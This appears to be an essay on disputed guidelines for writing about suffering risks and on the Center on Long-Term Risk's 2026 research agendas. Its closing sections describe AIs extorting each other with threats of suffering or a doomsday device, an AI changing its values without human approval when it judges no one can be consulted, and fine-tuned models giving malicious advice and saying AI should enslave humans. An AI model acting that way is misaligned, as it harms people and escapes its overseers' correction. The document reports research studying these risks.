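Someone who held all three beliefs might try to cause extinction or sabotage efforts to prevent it. Vollmer and colleagues said such attempts would very likely fail or backfire, and could increase suffering. They rejected violence outright and asked readers to report anyone who advocated it. They already argued against the second belief and considered the third a core idea of effective altruism, so they decided to do less to promote the first.

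They asked writers to avoid leading readers to contemplate causing extinction, present opposing views fairly, promote compromise, and put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. They preferred articles on practical ways to reduce s-risks to articles on how bad the future might be overall. The advice covered everything from social media to scholarly publications. If cooperation and honesty conflicted, writers were to choose honesty. That rule forbids false statements, but it doesn't clearly forbid leaving out a pessimistic conclusion.

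Nick Beckstead, who then worked for the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder of effective altruism, wrote companion guidelines for people who discuss existential risk. *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) asked writers to acknowledge that humanity could survive and still have a very bad future, and to state any assumptions that suffering-focused readers might dispute, such as that future lives will be good on average. It also asked them to discuss ways to prevent astronomical harm when they felt comfortable doing so and had a receptive audience. Five organisations and four researchers, including Bostrom, endorsed the document.

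Simon Knutsson, a former FRI researcher and by then a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University, thought the arrangement was improper. Knutsson (2019) objected that the two documents were not public and discouraged people from expressing a legitimate philosophical view. EAF's version also recommended Beckstead's dissertation and texts by several of his colleagues. In July 2019, the month EAF sent Knutsson both documents, the Open Philanthropy Project awarded EAF $1 million, and Beckstead was one of the two grant investigators. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that EAF might not have received the grant without its guidelines.

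Knutsson also described attempts to influence particular texts. Stefan Torges, one of EAF's directors, asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of *The World Destruction Argument*, which a journal had already accepted. The paper challenged moral views of the kind Beckstead seemed to hold. Knutsson refused and Torges dropped the matter. Knutsson did not accuse EAF's staff of malice, and said the evidence for some of the complaints was inconclusive.

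Knutsson doubted that fear of violence was the whole explanation. Critics of utilitarianism have long pointed out that it seems to permit killing everyone if happier beings would replace them. Knutsson argued that if the funder's circle worried about ideas that might inspire killing, they should have worried about their own ideas too. This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't establish that the circle had another motive, because people can sincerely fear one kind of extremist and overlook another.

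Torges said that both sides would gain. In a message that Knutsson quotes, he accepted that EAF would promote "future pessimism" and s-risks less. In return, widely read texts would reflect its concerns more, and EAF had already commented on a forthcoming book by the philosopher Toby Ord. When Knutsson asked whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, Torges first said that EAF could not share more information and then, according to Knutsson, that it was not interested in discussing it. The Open Philanthropy Project did not answer the question either.

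EAF was more open about the guidelines in its review of 2019. Its staff published them, admitted that they should have done so sooner, and said they had not sought feedback systematically enough. They also expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. It is still unknown whether Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a condition of the grant.

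A reader of the review called the exchange lopsided. The reader argued that people who value happiness and suffering equally already have reason to worry about astronomical suffering, so they give up little by mentioning it, while suffering-focused writers had to draw attention to arguments against their own views. EAF replied that both documents asked for honesty and some acknowledgement of moral uncertainty, and that balanced writing would persuade more people anyway. The texts partly support the reader, since Beckstead asked writers to disclose their assumptions, while Vollmer and colleagues asked theirs to go "beyond academic norms" in including the best arguments against their own position.

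### CLR's agendas in 2026

Most of CLR's current work falls under two research agendas. One of them, DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), returns to the problem of extortion and proposes ways to make conflict between AIs less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. DiGiovanni credits the idea to a 2022 paper by Vincent Conitzer and Oesterheld, whose earlier work on cooperation Rorheim had copy-edited.

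Surrogate goals are one example. Suppose an AI that cares about suffering expects a rival to threaten to create suffering minds. Its designers could make it also dislike something harmless, such as the existence of a certain meaningless computer file, and respond to threats about the file as it would to threats about suffering. If the file is slightly easier to make, the rival will threaten that instead. The rival can demand as much as before, but if bargaining fails, it creates a file and nobody suffers. The AI must remain exactly as willing to give in as before. If it gave in less often, the rival would go back to threatening suffering, and if it gave in more often, the rival would gain and the AI would lose out.

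The two sides do not need to agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni imagines one AI that demands a 50% say in the values of a successor, and another that demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Both could keep their demands but agree in advance that, if talks fail, they will fight without the device, which both would prefer to its being used.

AIs may not adopt such schemes. If conflict would do less harm, each side may demand more, much as insured people may take more risks. AIs may also prefer different schemes and fail to agree on one. And developers could rule them out by accident. They might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war might then kill everyone who could approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for cases where the AI cannot consult anyone. This could keep the option open, but the AI would have to judge when the exception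 applied, and developers make such rules because they don't fully trust its judgement. CLR plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would prevent these schemes, and to study when an AI would have reason to adopt one.

Niels Warncke wrote the other agenda, the *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which departs further from the early work. Althaus, Sotala and Gloor wrote mostly about AIs that cause suffering because they don't care about it, although they also discussed extortion and cruelty. CLR is now mainly concerned with suffering that is created deliberately. Its *Measurement Research Agenda* had already covered large threats, escalation and harsh punishment in conflicts. The new agenda adds malicious motives outside conflict, such as sadism and spite. If an AI turns out to be misaligned, Warncke would rather it were indifferent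 to people than hostile.

In this research, a persona is a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in a language model. Training a model to show one of them can bring out the rest. The Center on Long-Term Risk's list of research includes experiments by Jan Betley, Warncke and others in which models trained to write insecure computer code also began giving malicious advice and claiming that AI should enslave humans. Some of the models gave misaligned answers up to half the time. Even training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in music and architecture made about 16% of its answers misaligned. These results make it more plausible that a small mistake in training could produce a malicious AI, but the models only wrote unpleasant text, which is far less severe than an s-risk.

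CLR's researchers have also found a partial remedy, inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, so the model learns to show it when told to rather than in general. When they remove the instruction, the trait mostly disappears, although similar instructions can still bring it back. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025), in *A case for model persona research*, acknowledge that trying to instil or suppress such traits may be misguided, for instance if future AIs pursue some goal with perfect rationality.
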